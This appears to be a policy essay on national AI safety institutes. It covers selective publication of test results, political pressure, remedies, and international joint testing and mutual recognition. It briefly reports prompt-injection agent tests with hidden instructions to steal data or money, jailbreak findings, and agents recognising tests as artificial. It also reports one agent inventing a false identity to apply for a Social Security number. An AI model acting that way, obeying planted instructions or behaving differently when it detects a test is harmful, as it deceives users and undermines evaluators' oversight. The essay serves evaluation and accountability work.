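| Institute | Named home models | Named foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Two joint reports with Britain in late 2024; none listed since the institute became CAISI | Six reports on Chinese models since September 2025, one of them with Britain |
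| South Korea | One favourable result, for Kakao's Kanana | Only the two older models compared with Kanana |
| Japan | None listed | One report, on China's GLM-5.3 |

Britain's institute is hard to place in this table, because the leading developer in London, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

At least one institute, the American one, has published a damaging finding about a model from its own country, in a joint report with Britain's institute on jailbreaks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report is a counterexample to the sceptic's view, but it predates the American institute's change of name and mission.

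CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, so the public has seen only a small part of its work. Its reports on Chinese models use American models as the standard that the Chinese models fail to reach. In the joint test of Kimi K3, for example, two American models completed the simulated network attack in most of their attempts. This reads as good news for America because the report is about a Chinese model, but the same result would be alarming in a report about American safety.

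In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports while officials carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Yet CAISI published two reports on Chinese models in July and a third in September, so the pause either had exceptions or ended quietly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says that the center has stopped publishing its research. CAISI was still publishing over the summer, but it may have stopped since September.

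Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing its research. In his letter, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised CAISI for helping businesses to "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" and argued that open findings help all researchers. But his only example of a useful finding concerned DeepSeek, so even one of CAISI's defenders in Congress values it partly for its use against competitors.

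South Korea's national contest provides the most direct evidence that officials consider companies' interests before publishing results. On 20 August 2026, the science ministry released only the top score and the average for each of five categories. It said it had decided how much to publish by weighing the direct and indirect effects on companies, along with fairness and transparency, according to Seo (서, 2026) in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

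The release named LG AI Research as the winner of two categories. For the Artificial Analysis index, it gave only Motif's score, 11.9 out of 25, and the four-team average, 9.48. Readers could calculate that the other three teams averaged about 8.7, but not that LG had come last. The full scores came out a week later. These scores measured ability more than safety, and they came from the ministry, not the institute. But the institute works under that ministry, and the institute's safety results could hurt the same companies.

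### Innocent reasons for silence

Much of the imbalance may come from CAISI's dependence on American companies for access, rather than from favouritism. Unlike Chinese open-weight models, closed American models are available to CAISI only by agreement, and a company that expected every fault to become public might stop cooperating.

Private reports can also protect people sooner than public ones. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and told the company about them. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Publishing the flaws before they were fixed would have helped attackers.

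That reason for secrecy mostly disappears once a company has fixed the fault, and companies sometimes credit the institute that found it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT 5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by Britain's institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer because it has less than a third as many staff, or it may have given its findings to officials instead of the public.

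The second possibility is realistic because the executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could learn from a precise account of what an American model can break into. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House also kept its general framework for testing these models unpublished for weeks after finalising it in August. It is harder to see how an enemy could use that framework, which describes who tests what and when.

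Open-weight models help test the innocent explanations, because confidentiality agreements cannot explain an institute's silence about a model that anyone can download. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models, and CAISI has used one as a comparison but has not listed a separate assessment of it. Upstage has also published weights, which South Korea's institute could test and report on without anyone's permission. Lack of staff might explain some of that institute's silence, but adding a table of scores to the published list of models would have taken little work.

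### What scientists and repeatable tests can guarantee

The reputations of CAISI's staff are a good reason to believe the numbers in its reports, but a weaker reason to expect it to publish a report at all. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and he and his colleagues would damage their careers by inventing results. They would lose little reputation by obeying an order not to publish if outsiders never learned what they had found.

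Repeatable methods have a similar limit. They let other testers check CAISI's finding on GLM-5.3, but nobody can repeat a test that the institute has never mentioned. Outsiders also cannot rerun most tests on a closed American model with its safeguards off, so repeatability helps them check findings about foreign open models more than findings about domestic closed ones.

Political pressure can also reach the staff more directly. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor resigned within months. In November, ABC News cited two former officials as saying that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. This might bring the center more influence and money, as some people hope, but a tester who reports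 to the president's staff will find it harder to publish something that embarrasses the president.

### What other regulators can teach

Government agencies do give failing results to products from their own country. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-tests American cars and publishes the results. The table compares NHTSA with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and CAISI.

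| Body | Main source of money | Power over a domestic product | Publication of bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (cars) | Taxes | Can order recalls, but does not approve cars before sale | Publishes crash-test ratings, good or bad |
| FDA (medicines) | Company fees pay for roughly two-thirds of drug reviews | Can forbid the sale of a drug | Kept most refusal letters secret until 2025 |
| FAA (aircraft) | Mainly taxes on air travel | Can refuse a design or ground a fleet | Publishes orders to fix or ground aircraft |
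| CAISI (AI models) | Taxes | None | Has no general duty to publish |

Who funds an institute seems to matter less than one might expect. The FDA gets most of its drug-review money from the industry and still regularly turns down American companies' drugs. It cannot avoid a bad result by staying silent, as an institute that makes no decisions can, because companies need its decision before they can sell a drug.

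Even the FDA's refusals did not always reach the public. In 2015, researchers at the agency compared 61 refusal letters with what the companies had told investors and the public. The companies had issued no press release for 11 of the letters. South Korea's institute should expect similar gaps if it lets companies veto publication.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows the risk of a national regulator judging its own country's products. US law once required it to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Congress largely removed the duty to promote in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The FAA still stayed close to Boeing and let Boeing's own employees do much of its checking. The FAA and those employees approved the 737 MAX with software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019,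 killed 346 people.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, the European Union a day later, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the day after that. A congressional investigation later found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. This happened even though the agency had legal powers and thousands of staff, which no AI institute has, and its mandate no longer included promoting aviation alongside safety. Deleting "competitiveness" from the Korean institute's website would therefore achieve little if the companies still supplied the evidence and the ministry still needed them to succeed.

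### Which remedies would help

#### A duty to publish

A law could require an institute to publish at least the version, type of test, dates and overall result for every model it tests. Officials could withhold dangerous details but would have to say that they had done so. To meet this requirement, South Korea would need to add little more than the overall results to the list it already publishes.

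A duty to publish might lead companies that cooperate voluntarily to refuse testing. It therefore works best for models that the institute can obtain anyway, because their weights are public or the government paid for them. National models usually meet at least one of these conditions. For closed commercial models, lawmakers would probably have to require testing as well.

#### Secure jobs and budgets

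A fixed term would make it harder to remove a director after four days, and a multi-year budget would make it harder to punish an institute for an unwelcome report. In the United States, the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its annual funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, this would help protect CAISI from political influence. That seems right, although a protected institute could still withhold its findings if it had no duty to publish them.

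Some American lawmakers have also discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, and into Energy, State or War. Moving it to the Department of War would create a different conflict of interest, because that department buys AI and has its own reasons to keep weaknesses secret. The case for a move is stronger in South Korea, where the ministry that oversees the institute also runs the contest whose entrants the institute would judge.

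#### Registering tests in advance

Medical researchers register trials before they start, so that others can notice if the results never appear. An institute could register its test plans in the same way. If it does not want developers to see a plan before the tests, it can publish a digital fingerprint of the plan, run the tests and then release the plan itself, so that anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

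In the example with five tests, registration would expose the institute that reported only its best result. It costs almost nothing and works even if the institute remains part of a ministry. Officials can still choose easy tests or weak rivals, as South Korea's did with Kanana, but critics could at least object before the results came out.

#### Giving the questions to someone else

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes an American scheme that grades models on exclusive data. The scheme doesn't solve the problem of independence, because NIST is also CAISI's parent body. A university or a foreign institute could instead hold the questions, run the tests and keep its own copy of the scores, so that the home government could delay its own announcement but couldn't suppress the result.

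#### Outside review

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

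The reviewer saw confidential evidence and still published a partly unfavourable opinion. But Anthropic had agreed to the review, and a company with more to hide might refuse. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that outside assessors are usually vendors that the companies choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors.

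Another proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, would have the US Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards used in the classified tests. Those centres have staff with security clearances, whereas METR's approach might lack people cleared to see the most sensitive results. They would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government, so they would be better suited to disputes about technical quality than about political interference.

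A government could invite the same kind of scrutiny of its own institute. South Korea, for example, could let a foreign reviewer read all 42 sets of results in confidence and state publicly whether Kanana's was typical, without naming any other company. If it was typical, a few weeks' work would make the institute more credible. If the government refused the review, buyers would have more reason to be suspicious.

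## Joint testing and recognition across borders

A foreign reviewer could settle doubts about one model, such as Kanana, but few governments could afford to send reviewers abroad for every model their citizens might use. Repeating all the tests at home would be expensive too, especially for an institute with six testers. It would be much cheaper if Japan could accept Korea's test results.

### From shared words to accepted results

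Governments already accept test data on chemicals from other countries. Under an OECD scheme, if a laboratory in one participating country tests a pesticide using agreed methods and passes government inspections, the other participating countries must accept its data. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the pesticide. India takes part although it is not a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

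It takes several kinds of agreement to get that far, and AI has only some of them.

| Stage | What the countries agree on | AI models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | What terms such as "refusal" mean | Mostly in place for common tests |
| Shared methods | How to run and grade a test | Guidance for automated benchmarks, but much less for red teaming and agents |
| Repeated tests that agree | That different testers get the same result | A handful of cases |
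| Conformity assessment | What counts as meeting one common standard | Only for how companies manage AI |
| Mutual recognition | To accept one another's results or certificates | No known agreement on model safety tests |

The few cases of joint testing include the British and American test of Kimi K3. Conformity assessment is a formal check that a product meets a stated standard. Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the auditor checks the company's procedures and does not test whether its model will explain how to make a bomb.

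The EU's AI Act allows for mutual recognition. If the EU signs an agreement with another country, assessment bodies there can check high-risk AI products for the European market. Such an agreement would not cover the institutes' tests of general-purpose models.

### The Network

Most cooperation between the institutes goes through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed the name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom became the coordinator, and the members promised to focus on the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement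 and evaluations driven forward*.

Dropping "safety" from the name may make agreement easier, because two governments can agree on how often a model refuses a request while disagreeing about whether that is often enough. But a hospital choosing a model also needs to know whether it refuses often enough.

India and China are not members of the Network, although India has an institute and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. The Network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu without India's institute. Germany belongs only through the EU. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute.

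The members have published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined each member's part in them and found no later exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether three institutes get the same scores | Safety in different languages | Agents: leaks, fraud and hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for leaks and fraud, two for hacking, all unnamed |
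| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Test items | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 hacking tasks |
| Who ran the models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated part | Mainly Singapore; for hacking, Britain, the EU and Australia |
| Disagreement between human and model judges | Not measured | Up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |

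Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date. The exercises are still the best evidence of what goes wrong when several countries try to run the same test.

### One maths test, three scores

In the first exercise, the three institutes tested Llama on GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but Singapore's institute measured a score of 89.9% and the American institute measured 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. If the legal pass mark were 90%, the model would have passed in the United States but failed in Singapore.

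The testers shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their programs picked out the final answer differently. For example, a program might mark "$18.00" wrong because the expected answer was "18". After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Britain's score was 94.8%, 1.6 points below the American one. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.6 points. If the two runs were independent, the gap would be about two standard errors of the difference, which is borderline for chance alone. The British testers also seem to have used different worked examples, which may explain some of the gap.

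The institutes deliberately used different instructions on a reading test. The model scored 73.3 with Britain's simple instructions, 77.5 with Singapore's and 82.7 with the American ones, which the testers had spent more time improving. All three scores are correct, but the British one matters most to a town hall whose staff will type plain questions, and the American one to someone worried about a skilled criminal. A country that accepts a foreign score therefore needs to know which instructions produced it.

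### Safety in ten languages

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the second exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes translated prompts about privacy, copyright, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaking, and people judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and not harmful. On average across the languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable.

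Both models were usually a little less safe in other languages than in English, by up to about 10–15%. Jailbreaks were the biggest problem, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, however, both models scored lower in English than in their best other language, one by about 8% and the other by about 14%. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, cites the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) to support its warning that safety training can weaken outside English.

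A third model also judged every answer. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. They disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the model judge accepted. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked about running a DNA test on it. The tested model recommended legal advice but also explained what the test would require. The model judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human judge did not.

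Errors this large can hide a real difference between languages. If 75% of a model's Japanese answers were acceptable and all the judge's errors were too lenient, the judge's results would show about 94% as acceptable. The model would then look safer in Japanese than in a language where 85% of its answers were acceptable and the judge made no errors.

The report lists nine participants. Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages, only Japan and Australia repeated any of that work, and the others mostly translated prompts and judged answers. This gave the exercise a range of native speakers that no single institute employs, but nine independent tests would have been stronger evidence that another country would get the same result.

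### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

The third exercise, in which the United States took no part, tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, used three kinds of task on leaks and fraud:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains hidden instructions to steal data or money.
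- The user asks for something harmless that could easily go wrong, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contains a password.

The tools were simulated, so no real money moved. On average, the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%.

These figures sound worse than they are. An agent failed a harmless task if it did harm, refused, or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. An incompetent agent would therefore get a low safety score, and a more capable successor might score higher without being any more cautious. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each kind of task, which would help, but failures due to harm would also need to be separated from those due to incompetence.

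English had a slightly higher pass rate overall, at about 40%, but only because of the larger model. The smaller model showed no such advantage. With 156 tasks per language, and treating the results as independent, a gap between two languages has to be about 11 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Most small gaps in this exercise are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between languages.

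Model judges were worse at evaluating agents than chat answers. One disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Some mistakes were serious, such as classing a user's instruction to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The judges were usually too lenient but too strict in Mandarin, so testers cannot correct the scores by subtracting the same amount in every language.

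Human judges also disagreed with one another. For example, they were unsure whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. A country with strict medical privacy rules might fail an agent that another country would pass.

Some agents identified the test as artificial. One applied for a US Social Security number under a false identity it had invented, then advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Testers cannot tell from this whether it would have refused outside a test.

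The hacking tests were mainly about method. The testers changed one setting at a time and gave each model ten attempts at every task. Doubling the amount of text a model could produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, hardly helped. On the easier of the two benchmarks, one model solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and for the other model the figure was 57%. If two countries each made a single attempt at such a task, their results would differ at most about half the time, so they could have disagreed on up to roughly a quarter of the benchmark. Faults in the simulated computers also affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may be too low.

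More randomness in the answers made one of the two models worse at hacking. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but the official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, identifies it as Model F, probably because the labels were swapped. The error is small, but a government with only the summary would have set up its own test wrongly.

### Eight principles and five questions

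After the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. Put briefly, evaluators should:

- decide what they want to find out before they design the test;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its everyday performance;
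- check the quality of the test and the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and make the test resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

These are sensible, and the three exercises provide good evidence for most of them, but they are general enough that two institutes could follow all eight and still get different scores. NIST was more cautious than the British about how much the members had agreed on, and called the consensus "preliminary".

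The members had not agreed on whether every test needs a theory of how harm would occur, what to do first when money is short, how much to publish, how flexible a standard report form should be, or how to test a whole product instead of just the model inside it. Settling the report form may help recognition the most. If every institute filled in the same form, a Japanese official could see at once that the model's version was missing from a Korean report.

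At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members presented answers to some of the questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advised testers to first ask which decision a result would change, and to run quick tests before expensive ones. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold jailbreaks and questions about weapons. Singapore's institute argued in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that testers should pay more attention to finished products, because people use these rather than bare models.

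The Network also completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is much more specific than the eight principles. It recommends that testers always grade different models' answers in the same way, though they may give each model different instructions to see its best performance. Testers should try out those instructions on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and use the rest only for the final score, because the instructions might happen to suit the questions they were tried on. They should also compare model judges' grades with human grades, and keep the full record of questions, answers and settings.

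The document's advice on checking the test set-up seems too weak. The company that runs a model can make it worse without telling anyone, for example by compressing the weights, so the document recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores. It suggests doing this on the exploratory questions, but there may be only two to five of them. If a model should get 90% of questions right and a bad set-up has reduced that to 80%, it would still answer all five correctly about a third of the time, so five questions can reveal a broken set-up but are too few to detect slight damage.

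The document does not cover red teaming, how to interpret results, or most of the problems specific to testing agents. Countries most need common methods in these areas, though it was reasonable to begin with the easiest tests. The members plan to work on agents next.

### Formal standards

The Network's guidance is advisory, and nobody can certify a model against it. Formal standards come from bodies such as ISO and IEC, which include many more countries, among them India and China. Their technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 describes how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI systems, which gives testers in different countries a common way to plan and document their work. It does not set a limit on harmful answers, so a laboratory could follow it carefully and still have no basis for calling a model safe.

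The United States and Japan have done similar work on vocabulary. In 2024 they published two "crosswalks" that compare NIST's framework for managing AI risks with Japan's guidelines for businesses. A company that follows one can use the crosswalks to see how much of the other it already covers. The two do not match completely. For example, Japan's principles include education and fair competition, which are not on NIST's list of the qualities of trustworthy AI. A crosswalk helps people notice such gaps but does not oblige either government to accept the other's assessment.

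### Wider circles: New Delhi and Manchester

Two broader efforts include India and China. *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that 88 countries, including the United States and China, adopted a declaration at the end of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Later counts are slightly higher. BABL AI's *New Delhi Declaration Unites 89 Countries Behind Global Vision* lists the Trusted AI Commons among the projects the organisers announced alongside the declaration.

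The Commons is voluntary and has received little money, so it will not certify anything soon. It could still make it more common for testers to repeat one another's work. If an Indian team adds a benchmark on caste bias, with grading instructions and sample results, testers in Kenya or Britain can run it and see whether they get the same scores. Voluntary sharing may also be the most the United States will accept. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the American endorsement as a sign that the United States may support non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI.

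Other governments want to go further. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November, Canada and several other countries signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

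On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain will host the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

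The aim of independent checks matters most for recognition, but the proposal does not yet specify who counts as independent or whether one country must accept another's experts. Some detail may come soon, because Britain's institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement there would cover most of the countries that build large models. Singapore, whose institute ran most of the Network's language tests, is not a member of the G20.

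Burnham also offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. For a country without an institute, this may be more useful than a treaty. It could ask Britain to test a model and rely on the result. Recognition would go only one way, and the country would need to trust Britain about as much as a Czech hospital would need to trust a Czech developer.

### Why recognition is hard

#### Models change after the test

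A developer may update a chatbot every few weeks, whereas a pesticide's formula stays the same from year to year. A chatbot certificate issued in another country would therefore have to name the exact version it covers and lapse when the developer changed it. Governments already certify security products such as firewalls in a similar way. Under the Common Criteria, an arrangement that includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and India, a certificate applies to a particular version of a product.

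Open weights make it easier to check that a model is the version that was certified, because anyone can compare its digital fingerprint with the one on the certificate. The fingerprint does not cover the instructions, filters or tools around the model. For a closed model, outsiders have to take the developer's word that the version has not changed.

#### Countries disagree about harm

While judging Cantonese answers in the second exercise, Canada's institute found a prompt whose right answer depended on the country. The prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there. In Britain, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so the poem is protected until the end of 2035.

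Countries would disagree much more seriously about disputed islands and insults to a ruler. They could accept each other's measurements but judge the results for themselves, as they do for chemicals under the OECD scheme. For example, foreign testers could report that a model helped with 12 of 100 copyright requests and publish the requests. A British official could then remove or regrade those that British law treats differently. This works only if the testers publish each answer, not just the total.

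#### The most important results are secret

A government can hardly accept a test that it is not allowed to see. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials did not publish the framework or disclose even the measures that testers would use. A Korean official who learned that a model had passed would therefore not know which measures had been used to test it.

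Close allies can share such results in confidence, as Britain and the United States seem to do. This helps their governments, but a hospital in Nairobi would still get only a verdict, without the results behind it. Common Criteria members have a similar problem and generally recognise one another's certificates only up to a fairly modest level of scrutiny.

### What countries could recognise first

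Automated benchmarks on open-weight models are the easiest place to start. The weights stay the same, the questions can be public, and the Network has already documented how to run the tests. Countries could agree to accept one another's test data, as they do for pesticides, and keep their own pass marks.

National institutes would not need to trust one another completely, because checking a sample of each other's work takes little effort. Suppose South Korea's institute publishes a model's answers to 1,000 questions along with its grades, and Japan's institute regrades 100 answers picked at random. If South Korea's institute had graded 50 answers wrongly, the sample would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing all of them. If it had graded 10 wrongly, the chance would be about 35%, but ten errors can change the score by at most one percentage point.

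Regrading does not prove that the answers came from the model named in the report. If the model's weights are open, Japan's testers can check this by running some of the questions themselves. The scores should be similar, but the wording may differ, since a model's answers can vary a little even when testers set the randomness to zero.

Tests in particular languages are another good candidate. South Korea's institute can judge Korean answers better than Britain's can, and Kenya's has the same advantage in Kiswahili. It would be wasteful for every institute to hire speakers of every language. The worry is that South Korea would be judging Korean models. In the Network's exercises, one country's institute ran the models while native speakers elsewhere judged the answers, which suggests a solution. If Singapore ran Upstage's model and kept a copy of the results, South Korea could contribute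 its knowledge of the language without being able to hide a bad score.

Countries would take longer to recognize each other's red teaming, because the results depend so much on the testers' skill. Institutes could prepare by giving two teams the same model and comparing what they find. If each team found ten weaknesses and nine were the same, a third country would have some reason to accept either team's report. If only one or two were the same, both teams would probably have missed many weaknesses, and neither report would be a safe substitute for the third country's own tests.
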